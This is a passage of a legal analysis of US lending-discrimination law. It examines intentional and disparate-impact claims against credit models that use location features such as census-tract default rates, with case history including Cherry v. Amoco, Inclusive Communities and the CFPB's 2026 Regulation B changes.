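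Under the 2026 rule, only words or images directed at applicants or prospective applicants can count as illegal discouragement. The lender must also know, or have reason to know, that they would lead a reasonable person to expect refusal or worse terms because of a protected characteristic. The CFPB lists examples of acceptable statements, such as support for local police or advice to check a neighborhood's crime statistics before buying there. Several commenters noticed that the examples closely resembled what Townstone's hosts had discussed. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that decisions about where to put branches or advertisements no longer count as discouragement by themselves.

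These facts can still help to prove intent. Trident's customers never saw its employees' emails, so the emails could not have discouraged anyone, but they could show why the company kept its offices out of certain areas. The theory that avoiding an area itself violates ECOA, because it discourages residents from applying, has mostly disappeared. The Fair Housing Act may still cover such conduct for mortgages, since it protects "any person" and not only applicants, but no similar protection exists for car loans and credit cards.

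### Reverse redlining in Baltimore and Miami

A lender that practices reverse redlining can look good in comparisons with its peers because it does plenty of business in minority neighborhoods. Proof of reverse redlining therefore has to come from the lender's loan terms and how it found its customers.

Baltimore sued Wells Fargo in 2008, claiming that the bank had aimed expensive subprime loans at the city's Black neighborhoods and that the resulting foreclosures had cost the city tax revenue. In sworn statements, one former employee described steering customers who qualified for cheaper loans into subprime ones, and another recalled colleagues using the phrase "ghetto loans". This was unusually direct evidence of intent. The judge still dismissed an early version of the suit, because so much else had damaged those neighborhoods that he found it implausible to blame the bank for their general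 decline. He let the case continue after the city limited its claims to particular houses that had become vacant after foreclosure. Wells Fargo denied wrongdoing and settled in 2012, when it also reached a $175 million agreement with the Justice Department.

Miami brought similar suits in 2013 against banks including Wells Fargo and Bank of America. It alleged that they had first refused to lend in Black and Latino neighborhoods and then sold costly loans there. In 2017 the Supreme Court ruled that a city could sue under the Fair Housing Act for such losses, but only if they had "some direct relation" to the bank's conduct. Showing that the losses were foreseeable was not enough. The Court did not say how direct the relation had to be, and Miami dropped its suits in 2020 before that was settled.

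The direct-link requirement makes it difficult to sue over the later effects on credit models. Suppose one lender sold overpriced loans in Morgan's tract ten years ago, and Morgan's lender now uses the default rate those loans helped produce. The first lender may have intended to exploit the neighborhood, but it has no dealings with Morgan. Morgan's lender may have had no such intention, and using the default rate does not make it responsible for the first lender's intent.

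### Four ways a location feature can enter the decision

Whether a location-based model counts as intentional discrimination depends on the developer's reasons for adding the location feature and keeping it. If a developer knows that Black customers have defaulted more often in the company's records, and adds ZIP code as a stand-in because the model can't use race, that is disparate treatment under both statutes, even if the developer doesn't dislike anyone. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), an age-discrimination case, the Supreme Court ruled that firing someone to avoid paying a pension is not automatically age discrimination, even though older workers are more likely to be due a pension. But an employer does discriminate by age if it assumes that workers with pensions are older and fires them in order to get rid of older workers.

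This theory remains in the 2026 rule's official comment on neutral criteria, which sets two conditions. The criteria must "function as proxies for protected characteristics", and the lender must have designed or applied them with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging individuals based on protected characteristics". Sharma's test for racial pockets could help to show from the data whether the first condition is met, but the second depends on why the lender designed or applied the criteria.

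Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, concludes that the rule leaves claims about proxies untouched. That may be slightly too strong, because the developer could argue that it aimed to predict defaults, not to disadvantage anybody. The Los Angeles pension case suggests that courts should reject this argument, since the city was also trying to predict costs, but the comment's wording gives lenders a reason to try it. The word "advantaging" could also apply to a lender that chooses a feature to approve more Black applicants.

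The case is harder if the developer adds the ZIP code for ordinary reasons, learns from a colleague that it partly serves as a stand-in for race, and keeps it. Under *Feeney*, whether this is intentional discrimination depends on why the developer kept it. In the earlier example, the tract default rate had a weight of 0.5, of which 0.2 came from its link to race. Suppose an analyst shows that cutting the weight to 0.3 would make the model noticeably less accurate, and the manager keeps the old weight for that reason. The manager has acted in spite of the harm, which is not intentional discrimination. If the analyst shows that accuracy would hardly change, and the manager still refuses without giving a reason, a court has more evidence of intent.

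Under Arlington Heights, departures from normal procedure and the sequence of events leading to a decision can be evidence of intent. Black and colleagues learned from interviews that some firms keep red lists of banned variables. A manager who overrules the list to use one profitable variable has departed from the firm's normal procedure, and the record of the exception shows the sequence of events.

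A firm that never tests its features has no such record, which gives lenders an incentive not to test. Regulation B protects the results of some "self-tests" from use in court, but only if the tests create new information, such as by sending people to pose as borrowers. It generally doesn't protect a statistical study of a lender's own loan files, which is how a firm would look for proxies. Husch Blackwell reads the 2026 rule as a signal that lenders may continue this kind of analysis, but the CFPB declined to add the reassurance lenders had requested, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. A court could find it suspicious that a firm deliberately avoided testing, but that would be weaker evidence than a memo.

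In the third case, nobody chooses the proxy. The developers supply hundreds of inputs, and training produces a combination that tracks race and helps predict default. The combination may well "function as" a proxy, but nobody designed or applied it with the required intention, so the ECOA theory that survived the 2026 rule doesn't cover it. Another official comment further strengthens the lender's position. It states that credit scoring systems generally "treat all applicants objectively and thus avoid problems of disparate treatment", and that the danger comes from staff who use their own discretion alongside the score. That is reasonable for a scorecard with ten inputs that people have picked and reviewed, but less convincing for a model whose developers can't list the combinations it relies on.

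To prove intent, Morgan would need evidence that someone at the lender found out about the proxy and kept it for a forbidden reason. Without that evidence, Morgan would have only a claim based on the model's effects.

Lenders can also use location before anyone applies, by advertising only in certain ZIP codes. Regulators used to treat this as possible discouragement of everyone else. The amended Regulation B no longer allows them to, on the grounds that encouraging statements directed at one group "cannot discourage other consumers who were not the intended recipients". Consumer advocates objected that a lender could now advertise to white neighborhoods and leave out the rest. The CFPB conceded that some groups may be excluded from advertising campaigns, but argued that lenders' new freedom to address any group could make up for it.

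A lender that advertises only in certain ZIP codes because their residents are white is discriminating intentionally, but people who never saw the advertisement are not applicants and may have no claim under ECOA. They have a better chance under the Fair Housing Act if the product is a mortgage. In 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, under that Act over housing advertisements. It alleged disparate treatment as well as disparate impact, partly because a Meta tool helped advertisers find users who resembled their existing customers, and could use protected characteristics to do so. Meta settled and agreed to stop using the tool for housing advertisements, so no court ruled on the government's theory.

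### Is an accidental proxy disparate treatment?

Scholars disagree about how to classify the third case. Prince and Schwarcz treat it as a kind of disparate impact in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020). They define proxy discrimination as using a neutral trait that is valuable to the user at least partly because it correlates with a protected one. When a person does this on purpose, it is disparate treatment. It happens unintentionally whenever the protected trait would help a model predict and the data omit the reasons for that link, such as family savings.

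By this definition, the tract default rate in the earlier example is a proxy, since 40 percent of its weight comes from its link to race. But Prince and Schwarcz doubt that existing law deals well with the problem. The lender has no discriminatory intent for a plaintiff to prove, and in a disparate-impact case it can reply that the feature does predict default.

*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) starts from European law, where direct discrimination, the nearest equivalent of disparate treatment, doesn't require intent. In a British case from 1990, a council let people swim free once they reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men, so a 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. The council had only wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords held that it had directly discriminated by sex because its rule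 depended on an age that differed for men and women. If motive is irrelevant, it matters much less that a model has none, and the main question is how closely the feature is tied to the protected trait.

Sharma borrows from this work the idea of "proxy capacity", which is how fully someone can reconstruct the protected trait from a feature. A proxy can be a single feature (a simple proxy) or a set of features used together (a complex proxy). Sharma applies the idea to US lending and suggests that a model trained on such features arguably involves disparate treatment. Under *Feeney* and the 2026 comment, that argument is incomplete, because a feature can have a high proxy capacity without anyone intending to use it as a proxy.

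American law has something close to the European idea for traits that are nearly inseparable from a group. "A tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews," Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in 1993, and a court could infer the legislators' intent from such a tax without a memo stating it. A tract's default rate is much more loosely tied to an applicant's race. White people also live in Morgan's tract, and the model would add the same amount to their estimated risk.

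But redlining also concerns the race of the neighbors. Everyone in a tract has the same neighbors, so a tract label identifies the area's racial makeup exactly, whatever the applicant's own race. The label also identifies everything else about the area, including jobs and house prices, so its presence in a model proves little. A better test would compare tracts with similar default rates, house prices and employment but different racial makeups. If the model's penalty still rose with the Black share of residents, its output would look very much like the conduct that regulators define as redlining. It would also be the kind of pattern the U.S. Supreme Court meant when it wrote of effects that only race can explain. A court that followed *Feeney* strictly would still ask who at the lender had wanted that result.

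## The disparate-impact test applied to a census-tract feature

If Morgan has no evidence that anyone at the lender wanted to exclude Black borrowers, Morgan could instead claim disparate impact. The argument would be that using the tract default rate harms Black applicants without good reason, whatever the developers intended. Courts first developed the test for such claims in employment cases. In 1980, a federal judge in Atlanta applied it to a credit-scoring system that rated ZIP codes.

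### From *Griggs* to *Inclusive Communities*

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), Black workers challenged a power company that required a high school diploma and satisfactory scores on two intelligence tests for manual jobs. The diploma rule alone excluded a much higher percentage of Black applicants than white ones. A lower court had found no racial purpose, and the workers did not contest that finding. The Supreme Court still ruled for them, holding that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main employment discrimination law, also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". An employer may keep such a requirement if it has a "manifest relationship" to job performance, but Duke Power could not show one.

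By 1988, nine federal appeals courts had read the Fair Housing Act to allow disparate-impact claims. Congress amended the Act that year, left the key wording unchanged, and added three exemptions that would have been pointless if the Act covered only intentional discrimination. The Supreme Court relied heavily on this history when it took up the question in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc.* (2015), usually called *Inclusive Communities*.

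The case concerned federal tax credits that Texas gave to developers of low-income housing. A Dallas nonprofit claimed that the state housing agency kept the city segregated by awarding too many credits in Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. From 1999 to 2008, the agency approved credits for 49.7 percent of the proposed apartments in areas where less than 10 percent of residents were white, and for 37.4 percent in areas where at least 90 percent were. The trial judge ruled for the nonprofit because the agency had not proved that there was no less discriminatory way to award the credits.

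The appeals court reversed, because the judge had put that burden on the wrong side. While the appeal was pending, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which enforces the Fair Housing Act, had issued a regulation that divided the proof into three steps:

- The plaintiff must prove that a particular practice causes, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect.
- The defendant must then prove that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest.
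- If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by proving that another practice would serve the same interest with a less discriminatory effect.

Gillis and colleagues describe the same sequence for claims under ECOA. HUD (2026) has since proposed to delete its regulation and leave the details of the test to the courts.

The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, but it set limits on them. A plaintiff who relies on a statistical gap must identify the policy that causes it. Justice Anthony Kennedy called this a "robust causality requirement" and wrote that it protects defendants from liability for disparities they did not create. A single decision about where to build might not count as a policy. Courts should also check early in a case whether the plaintiff has evidence of causation. Without these limits, Kennedy feared, companies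 and governments would adopt racial quotas to protect themselves, and those quotas might be unconstitutional.

In 2016 the trial judge in the Texas case, who had earlier ruled for the nonprofit, applied these limits and ruled for the agency because the nonprofit had not tied the disparity to a specific policy.

### *Cherry v. Amoco Oil*

The closest precedent for Morgan's claim is a dispute over a gasoline credit card. Cherry, a white woman who lived in a mostly Black part of Atlanta, applied to Amoco for a card. Amoco's computer scored each application on 38 factors, including income, occupation and the company's past experience with customers in the applicant's ZIP code. Applicants with a passing total got a card, and the system automatically refused everyone else. Amoco rated ZIP codes from 1 to 5. A 3 had no effect on the score, while a 1 or 2 counted against the applicant. Cherry's ZIP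 code, 30310, was rated 1.

Amoco's letter gave three reasons for refusing Cherry credit: her level of income, her type of bank references, and "our credit experience in your immediate geographical area". She sued under ECOA in April 1978, arguing that in a city as segregated as Atlanta, the third reason amounted to racial discrimination. She also claimed the other two reasons were false, misleading or too vague.

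In *Cherry v. Amoco Oil Co.* (1979), Amoco asked Judge Orinda Evans of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia to dismiss the case because Cherry was not Black. No court had decided whether a white applicant could bring such a claim under ECOA, and Evans ruled that Cherry could. The statute protects "any applicant" from racial discrimination, without requiring that the race be the applicant's own, and it lets any "aggrieved applicant" sue. Earlier that year, the Supreme Court had allowed white residents of a neighborhood to challenge real estate agents who steered Black buyers toward it and white buyers away. Evans reasoned that a rule aimed at Black neighborhoods would also hurt their white residents, and that Amoco's refusal had directly injured Cherry. Under this reading, Morgan could sue even if Morgan were white.

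The federal government had filed a brief supporting Cherry, according to the Department of Justice's *The Attorney General's Report to Congress* (1980). The 1979 ruling allowed her case to go ahead, but she still had to prove her claim.

At the trial in April 1980, nobody disputed that Amoco would have given Cherry a card if she had lived in a ZIP code rated 3 or higher and nothing else on her application had changed. This established why Amoco had refused her, but not whether the ZIP ratings hurt Black applicants more than white ones. On that point, Cherry called a sociologist who had charted Amoco's acceptance rate in each of Atlanta's low-rated ZIP codes against the area's racial makeup, as estimated from the 1970 census. Amoco accepted a smaller share of applications where more residents were non-white.

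In *Cherry v. Amoco Oil Co.* (1980), Judge Evans of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia agreed that a plaintiff could rely on effects under ECOA. Without such claims, she thought, the law would reach only the rare company that openly gave a forbidden reason. But she found two faults in the plaintiff's chart and ruled for Amoco. First, it measured the combined effect of all 38 factors. Amoco might have rejected more people in Black ZIP codes because of their incomes, for example, and the ZIP code ratings might have added little. Second, it described each ZIP code's residents, who might differ from the people who applied for a card. Amoco did not know its applicants' race because federal rules barred it from asking, and Evans acknowledged that this made such cases very hard to prove.

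Evans then considered another way Cherry might win. She would have been willing to treat the ratings as "a mere substitute" for race if virtually all white residents had lived in ZIP codes rated 3 or higher and virtually all Black residents in low-rated ones. But most of the low-rated ZIP codes were mostly white, and 60 percent of their combined population was white. These ZIP codes included Buckhead, a well-known white area with moderate to high incomes.

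The 60 percent figure is weaker evidence for Amoco than it looks. It gives the share of people in low-rated ZIP codes who were white, but the effect on each group depends on what share of its members lived there. The opinion gives no population figures for the Atlanta area as a whole, so suppose for simplicity that a quarter of its residents were Black and the rest were white. Black residents' 40 percent share of the low-rated ZIP codes would then be 1.6 times their share of the whole area, and white residents' 60 percent share would be 0.8 times theirs. A Black resident would have been twice as likely as a white resident to live in a ZIP code that Amoco penalized.

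Evans described a comparison of this kind, limited to people who could have qualified for a card. She suggested constructing a hypothetical pool of people with incomes like those of Amoco's applicants. If the ratings penalized a high percentage of the Black people in that pool and a low percentage of the white people, Amoco would have had to show that the ratings made its system "more predictive than it would be otherwise". Nobody had given her the data, so the case ended at the first step and she never decided whether the ratings were justified.

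By then Amoco had already agreed to stop using ZIP codes. On May 1, the day after the trial ended, The Christian Science Monitor's *For the Record (2)* reported the agreement and said the company would pay a $200,000 civil penalty. Between 30,000 and 50,000 people it had turned down might become eligible for accounts. The Federal Trade Commission (1980) had accused Amoco of using ZIP codes in a way that in effect discriminated against Black and Hispanic applicants, and of treating some of women's income unfairly. Cherry could not have won the same change in her own case, because she had not asked for an order against the practice until the eve of the trial, and Evans had refused to add the request.

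A year earlier, the retailer Montgomery Ward had accepted a ban on using ZIP codes "or similar geographic factors". According to the Department of Justice, however, the complaint concerned the reasons the company gave rejected applicants. Neither settlement includes a court's finding that using ZIP codes was illegal. The *Cherry* rulings come from one trial judge and do not bind other courts. A similar suit over a gasoline card today would first have to overcome the CFPB's 2026 rule.

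### A worked example

Morgan's lender could produce the evidence that Cherry lacked by training one model with the tract default rate and another without it, then scoring the same applicants with both. The figures below are invented and assume 5,000 applicants and the lender's existing 6 percent limit on estimated risk. The last row gives the AUC (area under the curve), a common measure of ranking accuracy. It is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer, so random guessing would score 0.5.

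| | With the tract default rate | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants approved, of 1,000 | 560 (56%) | 620 (62%) |
| White applicants approved, of 4,000 | 3,000 (75%) | 2,960 (74%) |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| AUC | 0.780 | 0.776 |

With the tract feature, the gap in approval rates is 19 percentage points, almost twelve standard deviations from zero, so chance is a poor explanation. But this figure has the same fault as Cherry's chart, because it measures the effect of the whole model. In the second model, which omits the tract feature, the gap is 12 points, so the feature accounts for 7 points. The other 12 come from other inputs and would not count as evidence that the feature has a disparate impact.

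The disparate-impact comparison uses applicants instead of everyone who lives in an area. A mortgage lender has applicants' race on file, but a car lender would have to estimate it using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) or a similar method, which introduces errors.

A ratio of 0.75 is below 0.80, the "four-fifths rule" that many people would use to judge it. The rule comes from 1978 federal guidelines on employment tests, which generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. Lending law has no such threshold, and Gillis and colleagues note that neither HUD's 2013 regulation nor the joint policy statement on lending discrimination sets one. Many institutions still use a threshold to decide which gaps to investigate, and some commentators have suggested 0.90 for loan approvals. The model without the tract feature would meet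 a threshold of 0.80 but not 0.90.

Ratios also depend on whether one counts approvals or refusals. In the example, the first model refuses 44 percent of Black applicants and 25 percent of white ones, a ratio of 1.76. A court that looked only at the ratio of approvals could miss a large disparity in refusals. A lender that approves 99 percent of white applicants and 90 percent of Black ones has an adverse impact ratio of 0.91, which clears both thresholds, but it refuses Black applicants ten times as often as white ones.

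The requirement to identify a specific cause is easier to meet here than in the Texas case, where officials awarded credits through a mixture of point scores and discretion, because a model's developers can remove one input and count the decisions that change. But redundant encoding can defeat this method. A model might use local house prices and the distance to a bank branch as well as the tract default rate. If the lender removes any one of these and retrains the model, the other two may make up for it and approvals will hardly change, so none of the three would seem to cause the gap when tested one at a time.

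A plaintiff could respond by challenging all the location features together, or the whole model. In employment cases, a 1991 statute lets workers treat an employer's decision process as a single practice if they can show that its parts cannot be separated for analysis. No such provision exists for housing or credit. At the second step, the lender could also answer the broader challenge by defending the model as a whole, which is much easier than defending the tract default rate alone.

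Morgan would also need the lender's data. A plaintiff has to describe a plausible cause before a court will order the lender to produce it, and under *Inclusive Communities* judges should examine that description carefully. Cherry had a letter that named her neighborhood as a reason, but if Morgan's letter mentions only "insufficient credit history", Morgan may never learn that the model used the tract.

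### Is prediction enough?

At the second step, the lender has to justify the feature. Coots and colleagues report that creditworthiness is the only business reason courts have accepted for disparities in lending. In 2008, for example, a federal judge in Massachusetts rejected the argument that competitive "market forces" could justify worse terms for Black borrowers from Countrywide, a large mortgage lender. Morgan's lender therefore cannot defend a higher price by saying that people in Morgan's tract have few other places to borrow. It has to show that the tract default rate helps predict repayment.

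Courts have described the necessary connection in different ways. Evans would have required Amoco to show only that the ZIP ratings improved its predictions. In 1997 a federal court in Illinois wrote that a lender's practice must have a manifest relationship to "the creditworthiness of the applicant". Morgan could argue that the neighbors' defaults have no such relationship to Morgan's creditworthiness because they are facts about other people. Neither court had to choose between these standards, so the wording is weak evidence of which one applies.

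Lenders have a good answer to the second standard, which is that every factor in a credit score works by comparing the applicant with other people. Amoco also scored occupation, so a plumber gained or lost points according to how other plumbers had repaid. Even a person's own missed payment matters only because other people who missed payments later defaulted more often. A lender that could not draw conclusions from other people's records could not use statistics at all.

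But predictive power alone is too weak a standard, because a stand-in for race can also be predictive. In the earlier omitted-variable example, the tract default rate had a weight of 0.5, of which 0.2 came from its link to race. That 0.2 may improve the model's accuracy because it partly captures race-linked differences, such as family savings, that the model doesn't measure directly. If any improvement in accuracy were enough, a feature could become easier to defend the more closely it tracked race. Race itself would meet that standard, since adding estimated race and sex to the model built by Coots and colleagues made it slightly more accurate, yet lenders are prohibited from using either.

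A court could require the lender to show that the feature improves predictions among applicants of the same race. If the tract default rate helps distinguish Black borrowers who repay from Black borrowers who default, and does the same among white borrowers, it must do more than sort people by race. If the improvement disappears within each group, the lender's only remaining justification is the feature's link to race. Under this test, Morgan's lender could defend a weight of 0.3 but not the full 0.5. No court seems to have adopted such a standard, and Coots and colleagues note that nobody has yet litigated these questions for algorithmic pricing.

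Even a feature that passes may reflect other borrowers' circumstances more than the applicant's. The closure of a large employer threatens Morgan's income if Morgan works there or runs a shop where its workers buy lunch. It matters much less if Morgan is a nurse at a hospital in another town. A lender that knows where Morgan works could use that fact directly.

In 1980 the Federal Trade Commission settled with Hooper Holmes, a credit reporting company that sold reports on addresses instead of individuals. The agency alleged that some people had been denied credit because of the ratings of neighbors, relatives or former residents. The company agreed to stop selling these reports. The agency did not mention race in its complaint, which partly concerned errors in the reports, so the case offers only indirect support for Morgan.

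The size of the improvement also matters. In the worked example, adding the tract default rate raises AUC from 0.776 to 0.780, which means the model ranks the defaulter as riskier in only four more of every 1,000 random pairs of a defaulter and a repayer.

 

A difference that small could be noise. If the lender measured AUC on 5,000 past loans, of which 250 defaulted, the margin of error around 0.780 would be about 0.034 in either direction by a standard formula. Testing both models on the same loans makes the comparison more precise, but the lender would still have to show that the improvement is real. Stating the benefit in money would also help. If dropping the feature raised the default rate among approved borrowers from 4.0 to 4.1 percent, the lender would have about four more defaults in roughly 3,600 loans. Under current case law, a lender that proved a real improvement would probably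 pass the second step, but it could still lose at the third if the benefit was small.

### Risk to the property and risk from the borrower

Location is easier to justify when it describes the property. A mortgage lender loses money when the borrower defaults and the house then sells for less than the debt. Suppose a borrower with a $200,000 mortgage has a 5 percent chance of default, and the lender would lose 30 percent of the loan after a default. The expected loss is 0.05 × 0.30 × $200,000, or $3,000. If the house stands on a flood plain and the lender would lose 40 percent instead, the expected loss rises to $4,000, although the borrower is no more likely to default. The lender has not judged the borrower by the neighbors, because the house would carry the same flood risk with any owner.

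In 1988, Congress added an exemption to the Fair Housing Act that lets people in the business of appraising property consider any factor other than race and the other protected characteristics. The U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of an appraiser who considers a neighborhood's schools, and read the exemption as ruling out disparate-impact liability for doing so. The exemption does not mention lenders that use neighborhood data to predict whether a borrower will repay.

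Falling house prices are harder to classify. They are a property risk, since they reduce what the lender can recover, but they also make default more likely because an owner who owes more than the house is worth cannot pay off the loan by selling it. Prices may also be falling because lenders have withdrawn from the area. A lender that already has an appraisal and caps the loan at a share of the house's value may be counting the same risk twice if its model also uses local prices.

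None of this helps a lender whose loan has no connection to a house. Amoco had no collateral in ZIP code 30310 to repossess when a customer failed to pay for gasoline. If Morgan wanted a car loan, the lender could use the tract default rate only to predict Morgan's behavior or finances from those of the neighbors.

Home insurers have a stronger case for using location, because they insure against events such as fire, theft and hail, which vary from place to place. Courts have still allowed civil-rights claims against them. In *NAACP v. American Family Mutual Insurance Co.* (1992), the NAACP accused the insurer of redlining Black neighborhoods in Milwaukee. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the Fair Housing Act could apply to home insurance because mortgage lenders require it, so being denied insurance can keep someone from buying a house. Judge Frank Easterbrook also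 accepted the insurers' basic principle, writing that "risk discrimination is not race discrimination". American Family settled in 1995.

That year, in *Nationwide Mutual Insurance Co. v. Cisneros*, another insurer tried to stop HUD from applying the Act to home insurance. The Sixth Circuit sided with HUD, deferring to the agency's reading of the statute. A 2024 Supreme Court decision ended that kind of deference but left earlier rulings in place. Neither insurance case settled how much evidence of local losses an insurer needs to justify charging more in a Black neighborhood. They establish that a business that prices by territory may have to answer a discrimination claim, but neither a lender nor Morgan can cite them as deciding whether territorial pricing is legal.

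The Missouri Department of Insurance studied the credit scores that insurers calculate for individual customers. On a scale of 100, it estimated that the average score ranked 18.4 in ZIP codes where all residents belonged to minority groups and 57.3 where none did. A lender that dropped the tract default rate and gave more weight to each applicant's credit history could therefore still have a large racial gap, although it would be judging Morgan on ten years without a missed payment.

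### How good must the alternative be?

At the third step, Morgan would offer the model without the tract default rate as the less discriminatory alternative. It approves 60 more Black applicants and 40 fewer white applicants, or 20 more people overall. These are net figures, because some white applicants from tracts with high default rates would gain approval and some Black applicants from tracts with low default rates would lose it.

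The result depends on how closely an alternative must match the original. In 1989 the Supreme Court required "equally effective" alternatives in employment cases, and the lender could win under that standard because 0.776 is less than 0.780. Congress overturned the standard for employment two years later, and HUD rejected it for housing in 2013. Gillis and colleagues found other wordings, including "approximately equally effective", but found no agreement on what they mean for a model.

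According to the same researchers, some financial institutions consider an alternative if its performance is within one or two percentage points of the current model's, or within the current model's margin of error. Others accept an alternative that is less accurate than the current model but more accurate than an earlier version. Morgan's alternative performs 0.4 points worse than the current model, well within the margin of error, so it meets the first two standards. It would also meet the third if the lender's previous model had an AUC of 0.760. Morgan should win on these figures unless the court requires an alternative to perform exactly as well as the current model.

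If AUC instead fell from 0.780 to 0.720 without the tract feature, the lender would have a strong argument that the alternative did not meet its needs. Morgan would then have to find a better alternative, perhaps one that reduced the feature's weight instead of deleting it. The plaintiff bears this burden even though the lender has the data, software and staff to search for alternatives.

### Does the test encourage racial balancing?

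Critics argue that disparate-impact law pushes businesses to adjust their outcomes by race. If a lender approves 75 percent of white applicants, has a Black-to-white approval ratio of 0.75, and fears a lawsuit, it can reach 0.80 simply by approving 600 Black applicants instead of 560. It could quietly accept a higher risk of default from Black applicants, which would be disparate treatment, or try one model after another until the ratio looked safe. The 40 white applicants who lost approval might reasonably ask whether they were rejected because of race.

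The objection has official support. HUD's proposal to delete the disparate-impact regulation cites a 2025 executive order stating that the law guarantees "equality of opportunity, not outcomes". According to the order, disparate-impact liability creates a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination whenever outcomes differ. Justice Clarence Thomas went further in his *Inclusive Communities* dissent, arguing that *Griggs* itself was wrong because Title VII prohibited only decisions made "because of" a worker's race, and that the Court should not extend the mistake to another statute.

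The order's presumption does not match the test courts apply. Cherry lost despite a clear correlation between race and rejection, and the Dallas nonprofit lost despite its statistics. A lender can defend any ratio, however low, if its model is justified and nobody can find a workable alternative. In the worked example, the law would not require the lender to close the 12-point gap that remains without the tract feature. Dropping the feature also sets no racial target. The new model would apply the same formula to everyone, and white residents of Morgan's tract would also benefit.

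The U.S. Supreme Court has similarly told courts to concentrate on removing the offending practice and to prefer race-neutral remedies, and said that "mere awareness of race" does not make such efforts illegal. But timing may matter. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Court ruled against New Haven, Connecticut, for throwing out the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters had done better on it than Black ones. A lender that chooses a model before anyone applies is safer than one that reverses decisions after seeing whom it has refused.

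The objection is most persuasive as a prediction about how cautious companies behave. A ratio is easy to calculate, while proving that a feature is justified takes experts and perhaps years in court, so a lender may prefer to adjust the ratio rather than defend the feature. Kennedy answered that decades of disparate-impact liability in most of the country had not led to "dire consequences", but he offered no measurements of what companies had done. Treating four-fifths as a pass mark would make the problem worse by giving lenders a number to aim for. It would also let a lender with a ratio of 0.81 keep a location feature that does nothing to improve its predictions.

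## Which laws cover which loans, and who can enforce them

Whether a disparate-impact claim is available in Morgan's case depends on the purpose of the loan, who sues and where Morgan lives. The Fair Housing Act covers loans tied to a home, while ECOA covers every kind of credit. The table shows the claims available under each law if courts accept the CFPB's 2026 reading of ECOA. "Intent" means disparate treatment and "effects" means disparate impact.

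| Loan and federal law | Federal agencies | Private plaintiffs | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage (Fair Housing Act and ECOA) | HUD and Justice Department: intent and effects. CFPB and bank regulators: intent | Intent and effects | Own housing and credit laws, some covering effects |
| Credit card or personal loan (ECOA) | CFPB, bank regulators, Federal Trade Commission and Justice Department: intent | Intent | Own credit laws, some covering effects |
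| Car loan (ECOA) | Same as for cards, but the Federal Reserve Board writes the rules for most dealers | Intent | Same as for cards |
| Small-business loan (ECOA, plus the Fair Housing Act if a home secures it) | Intent, and effects if a home secures the loan | Intent, and effects if a home secures the loan | Same as for cards, where state law covers business credit |

The Fair Housing Act covers home equity lines, second mortgages and loans to improve or maintain a home, as well as loans to buy one, according to the National Consumer Law Center's guide for consumers' lawyers, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. A baker who borrows against the family house to buy an oven can therefore use the Act to challenge a lender's model for its discriminatory effects, but one who offers only the oven as security has to rely on ECOA or state law.

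When Congress gave the CFPB responsibility for ECOA's rules, it left most car dealers under the Federal Reserve Board. The CFPB's rule governs a bank that makes Morgan a car loan directly, but it does not change the Board's regulation for a dealer that arranges the loan. Both regulations rest on the same statute, so a court ruling on what ECOA means would affect both lenders.

ECOA limits punitive damages to $10,000 for an individual plaintiff, while the Fair Housing Act sets no limit in private suits. A plaintiff has five years to sue under ECOA but only two under the Fair Housing Act. Two civil-rights statutes from 1866 also forbid racial discrimination in contracts and property, but plaintiffs must prove intent.

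Federal agencies might not bring every case the law allows. Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order directs federal agencies, but it cannot repeal a statute or stop private plaintiffs or states from suing.

### The CFPB's case against the effects test

In the rule it published on April 22, 2026, the CFPB supports its reading of ECOA by comparing the statute with other antidiscrimination laws that the Supreme Court has interpreted.

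Its best comparison is with the federal law on age discrimination at work. One clause forbids an employer to discriminate against a worker because of age, and another forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status because of age. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), most of the justices agreed that the first clause covers only intentional discrimination, while a plurality read the second to cover effects as well. ECOA's ban on discriminating against an applicant looks much more like the first clause.

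The Fair Housing Act's lending section is a harder comparison for the CFPB, because the Court allowed disparate-impact claims under it despite similarly plain wording. The agency points to the appraisers' exemption in the same section, which would have no purpose if the section covered only intentional discrimination. ECOA's exemptions, by contrast, allow practices that could otherwise be disparate treatment, such as asking about marital status for certain purposes or using age in a statistically sound scoring system. They therefore do not suggest that Congress had disparate impact in mind.

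The agency also argued that liability for effects could burden developers and users of AI models and make it harder to use those models to expand credit. But it did not base the rule on that prediction. It wrote that if neutral policies with unequal effects escape liability under ECOA, this is "a choice of Congress".

One industry commenter supported deleting the old language but opposed replacing it, arguing that courts should interpret the statute. The CFPB replied that it needed to state its new reading because Regulation B had endorsed the opposite one for decades.

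### The case for keeping it

The best support for the opposing reading is the evidence of what Congress thought it was doing. The 1976 Senate report mentioned effects and also told courts to use *Griggs* and a later employment case as guides, especially in deciding which side must prove what. That instruction would make little sense for a law limited to intentional discrimination, because *Griggs* did not require proof of intent.

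Supporters of the rule reply that Congress had written ECOA's basic ban on discrimination two years before the report. But the CFPB itself says that Congress "reenacted ECOA in its entirety" in 1976, when it added race, so the committee was explaining a bill that contained the ban rather than guessing what an earlier Congress had meant.

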